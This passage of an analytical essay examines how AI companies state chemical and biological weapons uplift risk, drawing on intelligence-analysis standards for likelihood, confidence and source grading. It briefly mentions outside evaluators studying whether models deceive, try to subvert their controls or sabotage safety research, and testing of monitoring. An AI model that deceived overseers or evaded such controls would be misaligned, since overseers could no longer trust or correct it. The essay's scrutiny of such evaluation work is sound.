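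"Might" is needed because the definition changed in two directions. It now requires more from the model, but the weapon's potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the February version required damage far beyond that. In a system card passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says its earlier arguments that models fell short would still work under the new definition. That is reasonable where the earlier argument was that a model lacked ability, but it doesn't address a model that would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

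The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a model substituting for scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. This worry seems justified, because a model could also make a team more dangerous by speeding up the experts it already has. thezvi also argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to change a threshold, especially when a decision is pending. By Directive 203's seventh standard, a company that reports "threshold not met" after such a change should also say whether the model would have met the previous threshold.

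### Relative and absolute uplift

Even when every term is fixed, there are two common ways to state the size of an effect. Relative uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Absolute uplift is the first rate minus the second, in percentage points. The figures here are invented:

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
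| A | 1% | 3% | 3-fold | 2 points |
| B | 40% | 60% | 1.5-fold | 20 points |

A company could truthfully say that the model tripled the success rate in group A, which sounds alarming, or that 97 percent of the group still failed, which sounds reassuring. Counting failures instead of successes also changes the comparison between the groups, since the model reduces failures by a third in group B but by only about 2 percent in group A.

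Relative uplift is unstable when the baseline is low. If each arm of group A had 100 people, one more success among those without the model would cut the ratio from 3 to 1.5, while absolute uplift would fall by one percentage point.

The better people do without a model, the harder it is for any model to reach a threshold stated as a ratio. For its planning trial, Anthropic set a threshold of 2.8-fold uplift, and Claude Opus 4 reached 2.53. Because the internet-only group averaged 25 percent, a model needed an average score of 70 percent to reach the threshold. Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, so the trial could not show whether its uplift was above or below the threshold. If the internet-only group had scored above 36 percent, no model could have reached the threshold, because even a perfect score would have been less than 2.8 times the baseline.

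Risk also depends on how many people try, which neither figure includes. If the number of attempts stays the same, the expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the absolute uplift. Suppose 200 people like those in group A and five like those in group B make an attempt over some period. The model adds four expected successes in group A (200 × 0.02) and one in group B (5 × 0.20). With 30 attempts in group A instead of 200, it would add only 0.6 there, fewer than in group B. A trial can estimate the success rates but not how many people will try.

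The number of attempts might also change. If attempts in group A rise from 200 to 300 because people hear that AI makes the task easier, expected successes go from two without the model to nine with it, an increase of seven instead of four. A full estimate of risk would also need the harm from each success, which might differ enormously between the groups.

Almost no real figures exist for these quantities. Anthropic describes past terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons as rare and limited in casualties, so there is little data for estimating a rate. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

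### From a capable model to a greater risk

The argument from a model's abilities to a higher risk of attack has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model has the relevant knowledge | Benchmarks |
| A user can draw that knowledge out | Red-team studies and trials in which participants choose their own questions |
| The user does better than without the model | Uplift trials with a comparison group |
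| The gain matters to a whole project | Long trials, the history of past programmes, expert judgement |
| Someone intends harm and makes an attempt | Police and intelligence reports, past attacks, companies' records of use |

People often establish only an early premise but write as though they had established the last one. A high benchmark score, for instance, doesn't show that the model could help a terrorist, because a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer.

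A well-run trial that finds uplift supports the first three premises for the task it tested, because participants are unlikely to do better with the model unless it can offer useful help and they can get that help from it. A trial that finds no uplift is harder to interpret. The model may have lacked the necessary information, the participants may have used it badly, the task may have been easy without it, or the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. Benchmarks and records of the participants' conversations with the model can help distinguish between these explanations.

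The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. Anthropic says it is hard to infer from strong test results how useful Claude would be to someone carrying out a complex project over months, partly because nobody is sure how skilled such people would be and because experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge. More trials of the same kind would make the third premise more certain but add little evidence about the fourth.

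The last premise is about people, so testing a model provides no evidence for or against it. A company's records may show what a user asked for, and a police investigation may show why. Even if the user intended harm, other things would have to happen before any occurred. For novel weapons, Anthropic says that a well-resourced group would have to try to develop one, succeed, and then use it or release it by accident. It considers each of these plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely".

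Expert forecasts cover all five premises at once, which is convenient for policymakers but hides the forecasters' reasons. Two forecasters might both put the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 2 percent, one because she thinks models help very little and the other because he thinks hardly anyone would try. A new uplift trial should change her estimate much more than his. Asking forecasters about each premise separately would show such differences.

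Multiplying average figures along the chain can also give a wrong estimate, because the premises are not independent. The few people who intend harm may be better or worse at questioning a model than a trial's volunteers, so the trial's average success rate may not apply to them.

### Novices or experts?

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level both concern people with little training, and the largest public laboratory trial, by the research group Active Site, enrolled only novices. Some people who work on biosecurity think this emphasis is wrong, because experts know which questions to ask and can spot a wrong answer, and so should benefit from a better model before novices do. If companies wait until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have had the same help for a long time. The historical cases also point towards trained people. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate science degrees,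 and the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

The reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale, regardless of education. A country with 300 million people, including 200,000 biology PhDs, would have about 300 such people overall and an expected 0.2 among the PhDs. If a model raised the PhDs' chance of success by 20 percentage points, it would add 0.04 expected successes. Raising everyone else's chance by a little over a hundredth of a percentage point would add as many.

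No trial of realistic size could detect a rise that small, so a null result among novices would not refute the argument from numbers. But the argument depends on the uniform rate, which nobody has measured. People who want to cause this kind of harm might seek out the training, or a group might recruit people who have it, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The calculation also assumes that novices have some real chance of success, because their numbers don't matter if the task is beyond them even with the model.

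The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the argument about experts is mainly about timing and the argument about novices is mainly about the total risk. Experts could benefit first, and novices could still account for most of the danger later. That would be a reason to test experts for early warning, but a small effect among them would not prove that the overall risk is small.

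It isn't certain that experts gain more than novices, or that they gain first. A specialist may already know most of what a model can offer and only work faster with it. Anthropic reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on novel weapons, specialists generally found the model useful for the speed and breadth of research, but not consistently capable of original ideas. They also noted invented citations and poor judgement about which ideas were promising. An expert would be more likely than a novice to notice those faults, but would also need the model's basic knowledge less.

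Expert uplift is difficult to measure because experts differ so much. A biologist three years past a doctorate and a laboratory head with twenty years' experience are both experts, and in a small trial, chance could put more of the experienced people in one group. A crossover trial can reduce this problem. Each person does two different but equally hard tasks, one with the model and one without, and half of them use the model first. Each expert's performance with the model is then compared with their own performance without it. Researchers would have to show that the tasks were equally hard, and that what people learned from the model in the first task didn't help them in the second.

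The choice of user also leaves a gap in Anthropic's definitions. CB-1 covers people with basic technical training who seek known weapons, and CB-2 covers well-resourced teams that seek novel ones. A model might substantially help a trained scientist who lacks some of the knowledge needed for a known weapon, but give little help to someone with only an undergraduate degree. As the definitions are worded, that model would cross neither threshold.

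## Saying how likely and how sure

Once a company has defined its threshold, a reader still needs to know how likely it is that a model meets it, and how good the evidence for that estimate is. Intelligence analysts call these likelihood and confidence, and state them separately because either can change while the other stays the same.

Two trials can support the same likelihood with very different confidence. Suppose six out of ten people complete a task with a model's help in a small trial, and 600 out of 1,000 do in a larger one. Both results suggest a 60 percent chance that the next person will succeed. If ten more people then tried and all failed, the estimate from the small trial would drop to 30 percent, but the estimate from the large one would drop only to 59. Someone who had only the small trial would have good reason to pay for more testing before acting on its result.

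### Kent's odds

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalls that a senior State Department official soon asked him what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent, who sat on the board that approved such estimates, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance.

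Kent and a colleague responded by drawing up a table. Their first version started from eleven phrases and attached odds to each, which made finer distinctions than their evidence could support. The second started from the odds and had only five bands. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 percentage points. Kent reserved "possible" for things analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and he didn't want anyone to modify it with words like "serious".

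His list of synonyms for "possible" includes "could", and he hoped that readers would take "we judge" to mean "probably". By those rules, when Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 "could meaningfully help" someone make a known weapon, it means that such help is probably possible, but it attaches no odds to the help itself. Anthropic may instead have used "could" to mean "is able to", and a reader can't tell which meaning it intended.

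Kent's table never became official. He called his opponents "poets" and gave up on an agreed vocabulary. David Wark's survey of analysts and policy readers, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, suggests that Kent had identified a real problem. Respondents broadly agreed on what "probable" and its equivalents meant, but disagreed about many of the other expressions.

ODNI's directive now gives American analysts an official scale. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British one, the Probability Yardstick.

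| US terms | US range | Nearest British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| No separate term | – | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | No separate term | – |
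| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

An American analyst who writes "unlikely" may mean a probability as high as 45 percent, while a British analyst means about 35 percent at most. British analysts also have a fixed meaning for "realistic possibility", which is similar to the phrase that caused Kent's trouble.

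### What readers make of the words

A scale helps only if readers know about it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues asked 924 people what probabilities they took the American terms to mean in a set of statements. When the terms weren't explained, the answers matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets straight after the term raised this to 66 percent. Putting the ranges in a clickable table, or in a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, made little difference.

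The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a similar scale. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported that members of the public in 24 countries took the panel's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Someone who read "very unlikely", for example, would tend to imagine a larger chance than the scientists meant. Readers again came closer to the intended meaning when the phrases included numbers.

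Printing the numbers doesn't completely solve the problem, since about a third of the answers in Wintle's experiment still fell outside the range when the figures were shown. But it adds only a few characters. People also tend to assume that others understand these phrases as they do, so without numbers neither the writer nor the reader has any reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

### High, moderate and low confidence

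American agencies usually describe confidence as high, moderate or low. OODA Loop (2023), a security news site, reproduces their definitions. High confidence generally means that analysts had high-quality information. Moderate confidence may mean that the information is plausible but lacks enough corroboration, or that it allows several interpretations. Low confidence means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmented, or that the analysts have serious concerns about their sources.

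An internal paper by the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, points out that ODNI never defined the confidence levels in Directive 203. Every agency based its confidence mainly on the quality of its sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The 2002 estimate on Iraq used confidence levels without explaining them. Many analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default.

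The university describes likelihood and confidence as "separate but not separable". Its example is an analyst who writes that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, and then states low confidence in that judgement. This makes little sense, because an analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain of an invasion.

British analysts use the same three levels but assess them with a standard tool. According to the UK government, they consider the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. AI is a volatile subject because companies replace their models so quickly, so even an excellent uplift trial may support only moderate confidence.

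Assessments of the origin of COVID-19 give both a likelihood and a confidence level. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that the virus more likely came from a laboratory than from nature. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency had no new intelligence. Someone who heard only that the CIA favoured a laboratory origin would not have known how easily the judgement could change. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reports that most agencies "assess with low confidence" that the virus "probably" was not genetically engineered. ODNI's own directive forbids combining the two in one sentence like this, because a hurried reader may take "low confidence" and "probably" as two descriptions of the same thing.

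### "Very low but not negligible"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as "low", but "with substantial uncertainty". Its overall assessment for known weapons includes no percentage or time period. A reader might consider one chance in a thousand each month and one chance in a thousand over ten years both very low, although the first is more than a hundred times greater. Anthropic also did not set a death toll at which an event becomes catastrophic. It wrote that it uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms.

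Anthropic also applied the phrase "very low but not negligible" to both the risk its own models add and the industry-wide risk. One could be several times larger than the other and the phrase would still fit both.

Adopting the directive's scale wouldn't fix this. ODNI designed it for questions such as whether a government will fall, so its lowest band runs from 1 to 5 percent. A 4 percent chance of catastrophe each year is terrifying, while a chance of one in 100,000 may be tolerable. The scale has no word for the smaller figure, so a company would have to give odds, or at least an order of magnitude.

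Anthropic has shown that it can make numerical predictions. In 2025 it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known way around its biological filters would generally be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. In February 2026 it reported that it knew of no such day in more than six months. Readers could compare the prediction with what happened because it included a number. Anthropic added in a footnote that it would consider periods when the filters were down and harmful questions got answers somewhat worse, and that it expected them to be rare.

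Constantin reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks would not have kept out those the filters were meant to stop. The same fault kept the traffic out of the company's review systems, which helps to explain why nobody noticed for eleven months.

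Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report and raised its February risk rating for its models from "very low" to "low". According to Webull, the company also rated the current risk "low" for both known and novel weapons, and again stressed the uncertainty about novel ones. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

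### Did Anthropic explain the change?

On known weapons, Anthropic largely met ODNI's seventh standard, on changes of judgement. Few intelligence agencies would correct themselves in public as it did. Anthropic described what it had discovered, admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and corrected the old rating rather than just publishing a new one.

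The explanation has a gap of its own, however, because a reader might ask why the rating went up when Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

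There are two good answers. First, a rating describes how much danger there was before anyone knew the outcome. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still taken a risk. Second, the discovery made Anthropic think it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us", which is a reason to raise the estimate even if this lapse did no harm.

The search itself deserves moderate confidence at best. How reassuring it is depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. The sample of 30 is also small. If staff drew it from the roughly 380 flagged conversations attributed to safety testing, about 35 of the 380 could still be something else, even though staff found nothing wrong in the sample.

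Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models in the same report, for a different kind of reason. Constantin quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that it chose "low" to reflect uncertainty. The rating combines how likely the danger is with how sure Anthropic is, so a reader who sees only the rating will think that Anthropic found the danger to be greater, when it had mainly become less sure. Anthropic handled its assessment of automated research better, because it told the reader what had changed and why. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, it wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

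Doubt should sometimes affect the likelihood, though. When a probability is very small, doubt about the reasoning can make up most of it. Suppose an analyst calculates a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the calculation overlooks something important and the true figure is about 5 percent. The overall probability is then about 0.6 percent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5), six times the calculated figure. So "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" is hard to interpret. Either Anthropic has already included the uncertainty in "low", or the risk is higher than "low" suggests.

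### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. It held "this judgment with some uncertainty", which could refer to either judgement or both. Doubt about CB-1 would mean the model may be less dangerous than Anthropic thinks, and doubt about CB-2 that it may be more dangerous.

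The wording on CB-1 became firmer over the year. In February, Anthropic wrote that its better-protected models "potentially do meet" the threshold, but that it was highly uncertain about this. By the time of Claude Mythos 5, it said it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which a cautious company might do without believing that the model has them. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote that "we judge that the model has" them. The change may reflect a real change of mind or only an edit for style.

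On CB-2, Anthropic had called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the Mythos 5.1 summary, it instead wrote of "some uncertainty", without saying whether or how its confidence had changed. It used different wording again for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, describing the uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons as "limited", with uncertainty about its extent.

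The outside reviewers who criticised the Mythos 5.1 card agreed that the model is unlikely to meet CB-2, but they objected to the evidence. The conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of specialists. There may have been fewer than ten of them, with only three for chemical weapons. Even if all three thought the model fell short, three people are too few to rule out that most similar specialists would disagree. The reviewers also suspected that in one automated test the human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. They found no sign that anyone outside the company had checked its biology and chemistry results, although Anthropic had sought outside checks in other areas. They thought this level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

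In the directive's terms, the reviewers accepted the likelihood and questioned the confidence. But if the automated test did understate what the model can do, the likelihood should change a little too.

Outside reviewers can also doubt the evidence without giving a likelihood of their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR could hold that view and still think the risk was very low.

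The judgement on CB-2 might read as follows if Anthropic wrote it to the directive's standard. Italics mark what neither the company's summary nor the outside reviewers provide.

> Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.1 is *(term from the scale, with its range)* to be able to replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. We have *(high, moderate or low)* confidence in this judgement. Our evidence comes mainly from *(exact number)* specialists who tried the model, and partly from automated tests. We assume that specialists can tell from a short trial how much the model would help a team over many months. If they can't, the model may be *(how much)* more useful than we think. Our confidence is *(higher than, lower than or the same as)* it was for our judgement on Mythos 5, because *(reason)*. We would change our view if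 *(test result)*.

Anthropic could probably fill in most of these blanks in an afternoon. The effect of the assumption would be the hardest, because the company has acknowledged doubts about long projects.

The term in the first sentence would also need some thought. The outside reviewers wrote "unlikely", which on the American scale means a chance of 20 to 45 percent. If they meant a chance in that range, Anthropic gave vetted organisations a model with perhaps a one-in-three chance of being able to replace the world's scarcest weapons-relevant expertise. They very likely meant a lower probability, but readers who know the scale couldn't tell.

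### Would numbers be falsely precise?

One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". The UK government expresses likelihood in words for a similar reason. Most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent might look too exact. This worry is reasonable, because nobody knows whether the annual chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 0.3 or 0.4 percent, and a company that printed either figure would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have.

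Writers can avoid this by giving a wide range. "Between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year" shows how little the writer knows, but is still far more informative than "low". A reader who thinks the chance is one in 20 can see that they disagree.

There is also evidence that forecasters' numbers contain more information than the objection assumes. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world events, rounded them into broad bands, including bands like those that American analysts use, and scored them against what happened. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals, which should not have happened if the exact figures were meaningless. Rounding can change forecasts of rare events drastically. A forecast of 0.1 percent, moved to the middle of the directive's lowest band, becomes 3 percent.

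In experiments that Friedman and other colleagues published in 2017, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if numbers misled readers into being too confident. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were less accurate. A company that starts publishing probabilities should therefore keep a record of how accurate they turn out to be.

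That is harder for weapons than for the tournament, where forecasters answered many questions and soon learned the results. Catastrophic attacks are so rare that decades might pass before anyone could tell whether 0.01 or 1 percent was the better estimate. Companies could practise on questions that are answered sooner. Before a trial, they could publish the probability that people with the model will outscore the internet-only group by a given amount. Anthropic could also state how likely it is that another lapse in its filters will be discovered before the next risk report, so that readers have something to check its "increased likelihood" against.

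## Who produced the evidence and what is missing

Most of the public evidence on uplift comes from companies that sell the models or from people those companies pay. This affects how much confidence a reader should have in the evidence, though it doesn't make it wrong. Intelligence analysts judge a source by its access to the facts, its track record, its motives, and whether anyone independent has confirmed its reports.

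For uplift, access means being able to use the model without safeguards and see the raw results. Track record is harder to judge, because no company's estimate of catastrophic risk has had a real test yet. Readers can still make smaller checks, such as whether the figures add up and whether the company corrects its mistakes.

### Grading the source and the report

Many Western military and police analysts use a two-part grade, often called the Admiralty Code, that began with British naval intelligence. A letter describes the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge it. A number describes the report itself: 1 (confirmed by other sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful), 5 (improbable) or 6 (cannot be judged).

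The source and the information are graded separately because a reliable source can be mistaken and a liar can tell the truth. Curveball's story was technically plausible, but that should not have improved his reliability grade. In practice, people tend to base one grade on the other. A 1968 US Army study found that most pairs matched, with A sources getting 1s, B sources getting 2s, and so on. Someone who admires a company could make the same mistake by trusting the results of its uplift trial because of who ran it.

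### Companies have motives in both directions

AI companies have the best access to evidence. Only they can test a model before anyone else sees it, and only they hold the full records of how customers use it.

AI companies have good reasons to reassure people. A finding of high uplift can delay a release, worry regulators and give lawyers evidence to use against the company. It can also oblige the company to add filters that irritate legitimate biologists, who may then switch to a competitor.

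But companies also have reasons to make their models look dangerous. A model that could help build a weapon is evidently capable, which may attract investors and staff. Warnings can also encourage governments to write rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* mentions both motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI companies lack incentives to be honest about risk, and critics argue that AI leaders play up the danger to get favourable regulation.

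These motives don't cancel out, and a reader usually can't tell which was stronger. It helps to ask whether a particular claim hurt or helped the company. When Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, it accepted expense and complaints because of evidence it called inconclusive, so a wish to reassure people is an unlikely motive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the model Beam adds an "immaterial" amount to biological weapons capability compared with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Any developer would welcome that result, so the trial behind it deserves a closer look, though the result may be correct.

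Outside checks do find errors. METR discovered that the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR considered the survey weak evidence even without this error, but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. In Admiralty Code terms, it gave the company's evidence a poor credibility rating but confirmed the conclusion with other evidence. No outside group has published a similar check of Anthropic's biology trials.

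### Contractors, governments, nonprofits and academics

Contractors often know more about weapons than the AI companies that hire them. Anthropic consulted the firm Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio about how an attack might happen. Deloitte then graded the plans in Anthropic's planning trial, and its staff spent three days questioning Opus 4 to see how much it would help with a known biological weapon. The staff concluded that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

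Deloitte's assessment is public only as a few lines in a table published by Anthropic. Anthropic chose the task, paid for the work and decided how much to publish, and a firm that wants another contract has some reason to soften criticism of its client. ODNI tells analysts to cite the most original source available, which here would be Deloitte's full report.

Government institutes do not sell AI models. The UK AI Security Institute tests many models before release, and its 2025 review of trends found that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some laboratory troubleshooting questions. But the institute depends on companies for early access and often has little time for testing. According to Anthropic, it spent three working days before release testing Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research, not for help with weapons.

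The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Its remit includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, but the department also expects it to defend American interests in AI. When CAISI published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary used the occasion to warn against relying on foreign AI. A government can also have a preferred result, although the secretary's warning doesn't discredit the evaluation.

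METR is a nonprofit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges also points out that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. The second objection seems stronger. Friends at a company might soften a reviewer's tone, but METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which it could not have done if Anthropic had refused to show it the evidence.

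Academics have less to gain from any particular answer, although they benefit from a striking result, whether it is alarming or debunking. Journals expect them to publish their methods. Academics usually have to test the version of a model that ordinary customers get, with its safeguards on, and companies may have replaced that model by the time the paper appears.

An analyst might grade some of these sources as follows. The letter grades are rough, and another analyst could reasonably rate any source one grade higher or lower.

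| Source | Report | Source grade | Report grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4 | B | 3 | Full access and a record of admitting mistakes, but small groups |
| Paid contractor | Deloitte's three-day test of Opus 4 | C | 3 | Relevant expertise, but the public has only the client's summary |
| Government institute | The UK institute's finding on troubleshooting | B | 2 | No product to sell, and SecureBio's virology test points the same way |
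| Nonprofit | Active Site's laboratory trial of novices | B | 2 | Large by the standards of the field, with random assignment |
| Academics | A first trial by a new university team | F | Depends on the paper | No track record, but readers can inspect the method |

None of them gets a 1, because nobody has independently repeated the same test on the same model and published the result.

### Redactions and secret questions

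Readers can't check everything in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, because the company redacted some of the text. It says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. Readers concerned about weapons should welcome the first kind of redaction, but the second mainly protects the company.

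Redactions matter less when someone outside has read the original. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the full report and assessed Anthropic's redactions. The redactions were more serious in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that this evidence was removed, so readers at least know that they can't check most of the support for its conclusions.

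Companies also keep test questions secret, for a good scientific reason. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a model's score can be inflated when the questions resemble text from its training. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) therefore combines public tests with private ones, which include tasks that correspond closely to work on harmful agents. Publishing those tasks would be dangerous and would also make the tests less reliable. But without access to the questions, outsiders can't judge whether they are too easy or whether they have much to do with weapons.

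A company can describe a test well even when the test is secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) found little consistency in the details that companies provide, so it offers developers a checklist of what to report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to recent model reports. The checklist's first version covers only benchmarks, so a company could satisfy every item and still tell readers almost nothing about its trials with people.

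### Does the new evaluator access cover weapons?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

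Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. SecureBio is the only biosecurity specialist among them, and it already helps write Anthropic's biology tests, so it may end up judging its own work.

Accenture's job includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards, and this testing might extend to weapons. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would not gain from a finding that frightened its clients.

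OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company names four assessors, and none of them is there to study chemical or biological weapons:

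- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their subject as whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
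- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

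These programmes should tell the public more about whether models misbehave. They will add little about how much models help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and neither company's list includes a chemical weapons specialist. A company can truthfully describe its safety work as independently evaluated even if no outsider has examined its weapons tests.

### Several documents, one trial

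Circular reporting happens when one piece of information reaches an analyst by several routes and so appears to be confirmed. It can happen without anyone lying. For example, a newspaper prints a rumour, an embassy reports the newspaper story, and an analyst counts the two reports as separate sources.

Anthropic's planning trial has spread in this way. The company described it in the system card for Claude 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, then listed the trial in a comparison of seven AI companies, citing the card. The Institute recorded that the trial used groups of eight to ten people, whom Anthropic had hired through the recruitment firms SepalAI and Mercor. In February 2026 Anthropic used the result again in its risk report, in the column for Claude Opus 4.6.

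The system card, the independent nonprofit and the risk report all describe the same small groups of participants, so they may seem to be three separate sources agreeing that Claude helps people plan when they share the same evidence. The participants used a model that was two generations old by the time of the risk report. Anthropic disclosed in the table that the figures are from Opus 4, but someone copying the number could easily leave that label out.

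The Future of Life Institute's comparison also lists no human uplift trial for the other six companies: DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. OpenAI had run one in 2024, with 100 participants and the older model GPT-4, so the comparison is not a complete record of past trials.

The five kinds of evidence in the risk report's table also have overlapping sources. Deloitte or SecureBio helped produce four of them, and both had advised Anthropic on the threat those tests represent. If they were wrong about how an attacker would proceed, all four results could be misleading in the same direction. The fifth, a set of general biology questions, came from the research organisation FutureHouse.

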